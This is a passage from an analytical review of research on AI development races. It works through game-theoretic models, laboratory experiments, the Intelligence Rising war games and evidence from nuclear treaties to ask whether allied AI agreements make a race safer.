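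If *m* = 1 and four teams have an enmity of 0.4, each chooses a safety level of 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5%. If they merge into two blocs and enmity stays at 0.4, the formula gives 1.25. This is above the maximum safety level of 1, so both blocs take full precautions and the chance of disaster is 0. If enmity rises to 0.6 after the merger, the chance is about 17%. At 0.8 it is 37.5%, the same as with four teams, and at 1 it is 50%. Merging therefore reduces the risk unless enmity at least doubles.

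That margin is smaller if the partners were already friendly, because their merger then achieves less. Suppose each side has two teams, with an enmity of 0 towards their ally and 0.6 towards each rival. Each team's average enmity towards its three competitors is still 0.4, so the chance of disaster before the merger is still 37.5%. But enmity between the two sides now only has to rise by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, to cancel the merger's benefit.

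A pact that doesn't bind AI companies may also leave the number of competitors unchanged. If there were still four and the pact raised their average enmity from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity in these models can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would badly damage the loser's security. A coalition that shuts a rival out of AI's benefits therefore raises enmity even if diplomatic relations are cordial. A believable promise to share the benefits lowers it, which is a point in favour of the offer in Amodei's plan.

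The calculation also leaves out what partners gain by pooling chips and researchers, because it draws each bloc's capability from the same range as a single team's. Whether a stronger bloc would be more careful depends on what the competitors know about one another.

### What competitors know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realises that it must take risks to win, while a strong team has room to take precautions. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two blocs (*n* = 2) and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, this is *x*/1.8. A bloc with a capability of 0.9 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one with a capability of 0.18 chooses 0.1.

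If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap *d* between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to *d*/*e* and still win.

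With *m* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Competitors and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, 0.4 | 37.5% | 64% | 54% |
| Two blocs, 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two blocs, 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Two blocs, 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Two blocs, 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Merging four equally hostile teams into two blocs still helps when the teams have more information. The benefit disappears at an enmity of about 0.83 if each team knows only its own capability, and at about 0.70 if all capabilities are public. But when capability is private and matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With *m* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 1% with four teams and 3% with two blocs.

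Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that information about capabilities can itself be a hazard. Their result depends partly on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model a contest between two states in which luck also matters. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

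Decisiveness also determines whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and close competitors gain little by cutting corners, so public information is safer than private. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, private information was safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. AI development would be fairly decisive if more computing power reliably produced better models, and less so if progress depended on unpredictable discoveries.

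Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles without proving that it had them, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets four. Such cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

### What a lead is worth

The formula *d*/*e* is a simple version of Amodei's argument that a lead gives time for caution. A bloc can take more precautions as its lead widens, but fewer as enmity grows. With an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5. A pact that doubled both would leave the safety level unchanged. At an enmity of 0.8, full safety would require a lead of 0.8, which is four-fifths of the widest lead possible when *m* is 1.

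Even this may be too favourable to the coalition. A leader in the model uses any surplus for safety, but a real leader might use it to get further ahead, for the reason Goldstein and Salib give.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing rival might release an unsafe system before the coalition finished. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by letting the loser's precautions count too. Suppose two blocs have an enmity of 0.8 and don't know their capabilities, and the highest score still wins. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the researchers' formula gives a safety level of 0.375 instead of 0.625, and the chance of disaster rises from 37.5% to 62.5%. Each bloc takes fewer precautions because its own precautions have less influence over the outcome.

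In some races, a state takes greater risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version it can build is also the riskiest, because the state has had the least time to study it. A laggard has to use its most advanced version to have any chance of winning. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful that it understood better. In one example, a deployment by the laggard has an 11% chance of causing disaster, compared with 1% for an equally powerful deployment by a state that has caught up.

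Stafford and colleagues find that a gap between competitors is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If the laggard has little hope of winning, or wouldn't much mind losing, it waits and the gap is safer. Export controls could therefore leave China far enough behind to be desperate but not so far that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that other countries should try to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

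*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds another danger in an unequal race. In the model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it an opening. A coalition that used its lead for testing could face this problem unless its lead was large enough to survive the pause or it had an agreement with its rival.

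### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Armstrong and colleagues assume that, at maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse. In their model, if losing control would be bad enough, each state pauses out of self-interest even if the other races. If it would be somewhat less bad, each state would pause if it expected the other to, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. The larger the winner's advantage, the worse losing control has to be for a state to pause.

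*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster has no effect on when developers deploy. The payoffs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) show how this can happen. Let *V* be the value of the system, *S* the follower's share of it, *I* the leader's investment, *D* the damage from a disaster, and *p* the probability that the system is safe.

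- The leader receives (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower receives *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

A developer deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so the developer deploys when *V* reaches *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). If *I* = 1, *S* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, that threshold is about 2.1. But deployment isn't worth the risk until *V* reaches about 33 if *D* = 100, or 314 if *D* = 1,000. Developers deploy at 2.1 in both cases.

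The damage from a disaster cancels out of a developer's decision only because holding back leaves it in as much danger as deploying, since its rival releases an equally unsafe system instead. If one developer's restraint leads the other to hold back too, the size of the disaster affects the decision again.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that see each other's capabilities and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Both firms risk catastrophe whenever the leader's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. If this danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium in their main analysis, and the firms can instead keep pace with the threshold. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria.

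In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms that race increase their profits by 10% a year. Safety improves half as fast as their technology, so if they slow down to match it, their profits grow by 5% a year. If having technology more advanced than safety measures can handle carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off slowing down once that risk exceeds about 5% a year.

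An agreement could be most useful at intermediate levels of danger. It might move competitors from racing to pacing, after which neither would gain by racing again. The agreement would have to change what each expected the other to do, but it wouldn't need heavy penalties. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

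Pacing depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. When firms can hide new capabilities for a time, they can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines firms that can stop only permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the added risk outweighs the added profit. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for neither to stop, in which case disaster is certain.

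In *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. In that case, somewhat faster detection can rule out an immediate stop, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first, but even faster detection makes it possible again.

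These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information because they concern a different kind of information. A leader may be tempted to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. An agreement to verify a pause could therefore reduce the danger even in a race where publishing each side's capabilities would increase it.

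### Safer technology and riskier choices

Stafford and colleagues show that safety research can increase the total chance of disaster, because states that would have waited decide to deploy a technology once it is somewhat safer.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. What the states do depends on the chance that deploying their most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys while the gap remains. If the laggard catches up, both deploy a less powerful version that they understand better.
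- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys a less powerful version. If the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful one.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy their most powerful version.

Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but greatly increase the number of dangerous deployments. Once both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements only reduce the overall risk.

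Bitter rivals are willing to deploy even very risky systems, so a safety technique is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high. Moderate rivals need a larger improvement before it helps. This is a reason to share safety research with China if relations are very bad, although bad relations also make sharing harder. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one.

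Their result depends on states knowing the risk fairly accurately and waiting when it is too high. A government that already ignored the danger could not become less cautious. The type of safety progress also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that waits doesn't have to wait as long. A one-off improvement instead makes deploying today more attractive. This is an argument for agreements that fund continuing safety research and set a pace for deployment, instead of only sharing individual techniques.

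### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader might also share useful technology with a rival that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) take this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In one model, two states make discoveries in basic AI, any of which might lead to a "transformative" system that ends the race. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under a pact between them, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing. As long as the pact holds, the leader is sure to build transformative AI first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying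 for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

In the example that Stafford and Trager plot, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard races because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it stops sharing because it has too little to fear from a race. With other parameter values, the pact holds over a wider range of gaps.

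The range of gaps at which a pact holds depends on the cost of losing. When Stafford and Trager reduce that cost from 4 to 1, no pact holds at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. The range also depends on the value of basic AI. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even if the leader shares nothing. If it is very high, both states want to race and no pact holds.

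The model therefore gives a formal reason to doubt that Amodei's coalition would keep sharing the benefits once it was far ahead. Paying the rival with money can make this problem worse, because the leader keeps pulling ahead while it pays, until it can safely stop. A rival that foresees this may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

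Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can hold for some parameter values even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. But they assume that the leader can share useful AI without sharing the means to build transformative AI, and that technology the leader has tested causes no accidents when the laggard uses it. Both assumptions are doubtful for general-purpose models, which may be as useful for AI research as for medicine.

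*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model of when either of two states or blocs would leave an agreement. Each compares the head start it would gain by leaving with the safety it would lose. An agreement is therefore more stable if it removes a large risk and gives whoever breaks it only a small head start. Inspections alone may not keep the head start small if a state can keep its data centres ready and suddenly resume development.

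### Agreements that only some states join

Most race models have a fixed set of competitors and don't explain who would join an agreement. Environmental economists have studied that question in more detail. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no higher authority can make countries join a treaty or stay in it. Each country would prefer that the others reduce pollution while it shares the benefit. In Barrett's models, large coalitions form mainly when they achieve little more than countries would without a treaty.

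In an invented example, ten countries can each run a safety programme that gives every country a benefit of 1. If a programme costs 2.5, no country will run one alone, but three countries that each run one gain 0.5 each. This group is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop. A fourth country has no reason to join, since it already receives 3 without running a programme and would get only 1.5 as a member. The group of three produces a total gain of 22.5 across the ten countries, while all ten together could produce 75.

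If the programme instead costs 8.5, the smallest group that benefits has nine members, so nearly everyone joins. But the nine achieve a total gain of just 13.5, and even all ten countries would achieve only 15. The treaty with more members does less good because a large group forms only when the cost nearly cancels the benefit.

Cooperation on AI may be easier than in this example because few countries can build the most advanced systems, and Barrett's pessimism applies when many countries share the problem. If the example had only two countries and a programme cost 1.5, both would join, because neither would benefit unless the other took part. But a country that stays outside a climate treaty only avoids a cost, while one that skips AI safety tests might also win the race, which makes staying out more tempting and more harmful to members.

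Allied agreements can attract members by offering benefits that outsiders don't get, such as chips or guaranteed access to models. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A coalition that restricts chip exports has shown it is willing to bear some of the cost. But if it grants access in return for political alignment instead of safety testing, it can grow without making AI safer.

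*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. This supports merging competing projects, but only if the merger doesn't bring in new resources. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, and whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on how many firms there are. An alliance that both merges projects and builds more data centres could therefore make AGI either more or less dangerous overall.

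In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism*, any two competitors can make a deal that immediately raises the value of what both have. This brings them closer both to deploying and to the point at which deployment would be worth the risk. The alliance doesn't make an excluded state more hostile in either model, although the effect of merging in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on whether hostility rises. Estimating how much a pact raises hostility requires evidence about how people and governments behave.

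## What experiments and war games show

Race modelers have to assume how hostile competitors are and how they react to one another. Experimenters can observe both, though usually with students or online volunteers standing in for states.

### Groups in conflict

Allies may harm a rival because they want to, or only as a side effect of helping one another. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduces a game that separates the two motives. Each member of two groups receives money, which they can keep or give to either of two pools. Both pools help the giver's own group at the giver's expense, but the second also takes money from the other group.

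Suppose each player can keep a coin worth 2 or put it into one of two pools. Either pool pays 1 to each of the three people in the player's group, including the player, so the player loses 1 and the group gains 1 overall. The second pool also takes 1 from each person in the other group. A player who cares only about their own group has no reason to choose the second pool, so putting money there is a sign of hostility.

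Players gave almost exclusively to the pool that didn't harm the other group. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. Close cooperation therefore doesn't automatically make people want to hurt outsiders, which favours allied agreements. But in a race, anything that speeds up one side lowers the other's chance of winning, whatever the motive, so sharing chips with an ally hurts rivals in a way that sharing safety tests mostly doesn't.

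Laboratory groups have no history with each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These players were also reluctant to harm the other group, except when moral views divided the groups. In a second version, players could help their own group with or without helping the other, and they were more likely to withhold help from the other group when there was more enmity between the two. If governments behave similarly, hostility between the United States and China would show first in a refusal to share safety research. A coalition that describes itself as democracies against autocracies also presents the rivalry as a moral one, and players were willing to harm the other group when the division was moral.

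In many conflicts, each side spends resources to win. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared how much individuals and groups spend in such a contest. In theory, group size shouldn't affect a side's total spending. If a win is worth 100 to each person on the winning side, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, two individuals competing against each other should spend 25 each. If two groups of four compete, each group should also spend 25 in total, because every member would rather someone else paid.

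In the experiment, groups spent substantially more than individuals, and both spent more than the theory predicts. Groups spent even more when their members could punish one another. This complicates the case for merging competitors into blocs, since two blocs might each compete harder than a single country would. The punishment result is particularly relevant to a coalition that penalises members for selling chips to the rival, because those penalties push members to contribute to the contest. Penalties for skipping safety tests would instead push members towards caution, but the experiment included no such penalties.

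### Allies who must divide the prize

In Abbink and colleagues' contest, the members of a group stayed on the same side throughout. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, studied allies who might have to fight each other after winning. Two allies competed against a lone player for a prize. If the allies won, they split the prize equally in one version and competed for it in a second contest in another.

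With a prize of 450, the theory predicts that the lone player will spend 100 and the two allies a total of 50 if the allies split the prize when they win. The allies spend less because each stands to gain only half as much as the lone player and would like the other to do the spending. If the allies must fight each other for the prize after beating the lone player, each can expect to spend 112.5 on that second fight for an even chance of winning 450. Beating the lone player is then worth only 112.5 to each ally, and predicted spending falls to a total of 18 for the allies and 72 for the lone player.

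The published findings mostly follow this pattern. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over* (2012) reports that allies who split the prize peacefully put in half as much effort as the lone player, and allies who expected a later fight put in even less. Ke and colleagues also found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did.

An earlier version of the study (Ke and colleagues, 2010) reached different conclusions. In it, 240 students in Munich each played 12 rounds and earned about €14 on average. The two allies together spent about as much as the lone player, whether or not they would have to fight each other afterwards. When they did, they fought about as hard as strangers. Findings that change this much between two versions of a study can't support confident predictions about governments.

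If the published version is right, AI coalition members that expect to compete later for the profits will contribute less to the common effort. The coalition will then be slower and less of a threat to its rival, but it will also have less of the unity that Amodei's plan needs to offer the rival terms. The Max Planck Society advises allies to agree in advance on how to divide the profits. That would make a coalition more stable, but it would also make the members race harder unless they agreed on safety too.

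### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up people online, each playing a company in an AI race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development:

- A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half.
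- A safe choice earned 1 if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.
- The race lasted nine rounds on average, but the players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.
- A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

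In a nine-round race where the chance of a setback is capped at 90%, two players who were always safe would receive 59 each, while two who were always unsafe would average about 7. But a player who cheated once against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of 99. Small violations can be tempting even when an all-out race would be ruinous. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation, but that is less true if a narrow lead wins everything.

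Many players chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and players were no more cautious at 90% than at 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, which Fernández Domingos and Han had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices, but their rival's behaviour did. When the two players were level, one who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development next if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe.

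The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. Players who had just chosen unsafe didn't show this pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

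Even with these doubts, the way players responded to their rivals' choices supports part of the case against allied agreements. If a pact leads its members to cut corners, the excluded state may do the same. But players were also more likely to switch to safe development when their rival had been safe, so a visibly careful coalition might encourage care elsewhere.

The players had no way to make an agreement, so the results show how people race without one, but not whether one would stop them. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns as ideas for future tests. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game also can't show whether fear of a shared disaster would make players more careful.

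Researchers can run many more such races by replacing human players with AI systems, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same game. Simulated contests between AI "governments" could therefore overstate how firmly real governments would race or cooperate.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games include the armies, spies and elections that such experiments leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

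Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from university courses, student groups, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included AI experts, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

The players formed four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn covered two years. In it, each team chose two policies and decided how to use its researchers, without knowing what the other teams had chosen. Teams could also keep some actions secret. If a team finished its AI, a dice roll helped decide whether the system was safe.

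Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply. The more work the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat, but usually at least one team with a large research programme still did.

Blocs were much more common, and they followed national lines. Players for the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. The US government had to persuade its companies to cooperate, and they often acted secretly. These blocs differ from agreements between allies, because countries such as Japan and the Netherlands had no teams of their own. The organisers had tried extra teams in early versions and found that those without advanced AI research, or the power to regulate it, made little difference. The games therefore offer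 little evidence on whether a pact such as the San Francisco Declaration provokes China.

The war games are more informative about what happens when one bloc gets ahead. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing, the danger Katzke and Futerman predicted for a coalition with a large lead.

Other bad endings began with stolen technology. Spies took trained models or research secrets so often that a team could lose its lead on the last turn. Rivals also tended to start negotiating near the end, too late to find terms that satisfied both. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Cutting off chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the teams trust each other less. Military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety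 research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

Good endings nearly always followed cooperation between states. In some games they shared research or worked together on safety, and in others they paused before building AI as capable as people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that both democratic and nondemocratic governments will keep their autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "eternal 1991". They also think the best chance of a good outcome is to build trust for years before signing a treaty with strict verification. Even then, the outcome usually depended on a dice roll.

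In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final system the option of waiting, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players knew the risks well and had spent the game warning others about them. This counts against the hope that a leader would use its lead to be more cautious, although players who know a game is about to end may worry less about what comes next than a government would.

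### How far the results apply to governments

The laboratory experiments are better than the war games at showing causes. Abbink and colleagues could compare contests that differed only in whether group members could punish one another, which nobody can do with real alliances. The small stakes are a less serious weakness than they might seem. In the 2010 version of their study, Ke and colleagues doubled the prize for some students, and spending roughly doubled too, so overspending persisted. But no experiment of this kind can show how people behave when they might lose a war, or when a mistake might kill millions.

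Governments also don't make decisions the way students do. A decision on AI exports passes through ministries, companies and legislatures over months or years, with advice from intelligence agencies. That process may filter out impulsive responses, or may give more influence to organisations that benefit from rivalry. The results are most useful for rejecting sweeping claims. Halevy and colleagues' experiment refutes the idea that cooperation within a group always brings hostility towards outsiders, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular pact will anger Beijing.

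Intelligence Rising has more realistic choices but a weaker design. The organisers built a race into the rules by letting companies pull ahead unless governments act early and giving each team its own conditions for victory. The fact that teams raced is therefore not evidence that real states will. The same three people helped design the game, judged whether actions succeeded, and later interpreted the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and their paper mostly describes outcomes as "common" or "rare" instead of counting them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as primarily a teaching tool.

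The selection problem also affects the link between cooperation and good endings. A group that is cautious about AI is probably more willing both to sign an agreement and to invest in safety, so the agreement may not have caused the good ending. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which is better evidence of their beliefs about China than of how its government would behave.

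Serving officials would know better how their governments work, but games with them as players would still have limits. An official in a day-long game doesn't have to face voters, answer to a legislature or live with the consequences. The facilitator still has to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or a treaty holds, and those rulings may determine the outcome. Such a game can reveal a danger that planners had missed, such as a theft that wipes out a lead at a late stage, but it can't show how likely that danger is.

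A more direct test of allied agreements would give the United States and its allies separate teams and randomly assign a pact to half the games. Researchers could compare how much testing the rival team did with and without the pact. They could also vary whether the pact included safety rules or an offer to the rival, which would show whether the pact's terms matter more than its existence.

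## What statistics on treaties and alliances show

Governments choose which treaties to join, so statistical studies compare countries that may have differed before any of them signed. Much of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because researchers have decades of records on which countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, traded civilian nuclear technology or tried to build a bomb.

### Why good compliance proves little

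By the mid-1990s, a group of political scientists and legal scholars had concluded that governments mostly keep their agreements, and that the threat of punishment has little effect on whether they do. They blamed violations on vague wording, limited government capacity, or social and economic changes beyond anyone's control, and recommended helping violators instead of penalising them. If they were right, an understanding without penalties, such as the one in Shenzhen, could still work well.

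Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments rarely violate treaties but reject the conclusion drawn from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She finds that the orchestras in her district, which have cut rehearsals by 75%, make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a rival district, and she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments avoid treaties they expect to break, so few violations may only mean that the treaties were easy to keep.

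Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend. The choice of baseline can change the result. If a country has 1,000 missiles and adds 100 a year, a treaty that caps it at 1,200 five years later allows 200 more missiles than it had at signing, but 300 fewer than the 1,500 it would have had if the trend had continued.

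Several well-known agreements look shallow by this standard. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, roughly in line with both sides' plans. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows even faster. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that have tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If either cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a while. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Most treaties lack penalties, then, possibly because governments chose goals modest enough not to need them.

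Oil tankers complied far better with pollution rules after enforcement changed. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least several times the legal limit. In 1978, governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. An equivalent rule for AI would cover chips or data centres, which inspectors can find and count, rather than developers' behaviour.

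Downs and colleagues also suggest that a group might exclude states that would often break the rules, so that its members could set and enforce stricter rules. This might explain why many demanding agreements have few members, and it is an argument for starting with allies. They say they don't know whether governments have to choose between a strict agreement and a large one.

In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argues that states give up nuclear weapons more readily when they see signs that the nonproliferation system works and expect others to comply. If he is right, strict rules could attract members rather than deter them. An AI coalition might grow for the same reason if outsiders could see that its tests worked, although a rival that expected to win the AI race would still have a reason to stay out.

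### How researchers try to correct for it

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons, and each of the other 20 has a 10% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year. If only the 80 join a treaty, no member ever starts a programme, while an average of two nonmembers do each year. The treaty seems fully effective, although its members would not have started programmes without it.

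The error can also go the other way. Suppose that powerful states press the 20 interested countries into joining, while the other 80 don't join. The treaty halves the members' chance of starting a programme, from 10% to 5%, but the nonmembers' chance is zero. Anyone who compared only the two groups would conclude that the treaty spreads nuclear weapons.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the error:

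- *Control variables.* They compare countries with similar wealth, industry and enemies. They have to leave out anything that the treaty or trade deal itself may have changed, or they will hide part of its effect.
- *Matching.* They pair each member with a nonmember that seemed about equally likely to join.
- *Timing.* They measure the outcome a year after the supposed cause, which makes it less likely that they have the two the wrong way round.
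- *Natural experiments.* They look for cases in which something close to chance decided who joined.

The first two methods correct only for differences that researchers can measure, which excludes a leader's secret desire for nuclear weapons. A natural experiment would solve this problem, but countries don't join arms control treaties by chance.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed behaviour

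Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn in 50 years, and no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record is impressive, but the orchestra story is a reason to be cautious about compliance records like this one.

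In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from its members' prior intentions. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they treated each country in each year, such as Brazil in 1985, as a separate observation. They estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty that year, using measurable features that might also reveal its interest in nuclear weapons. They then matched observations that looked very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

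The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for nonmembers and 1.14% for members, about five-sixths lower. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire the weapons.

Other researchers have found less evidence of an effect. Of the 13 quantitative studies Fuhrmann and Lupu summarise, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so scholars disagree about which countries had one and when it began. Because few countries have ever built a nuclear bomb, reclassifying a handful of events can change a study's conclusion.

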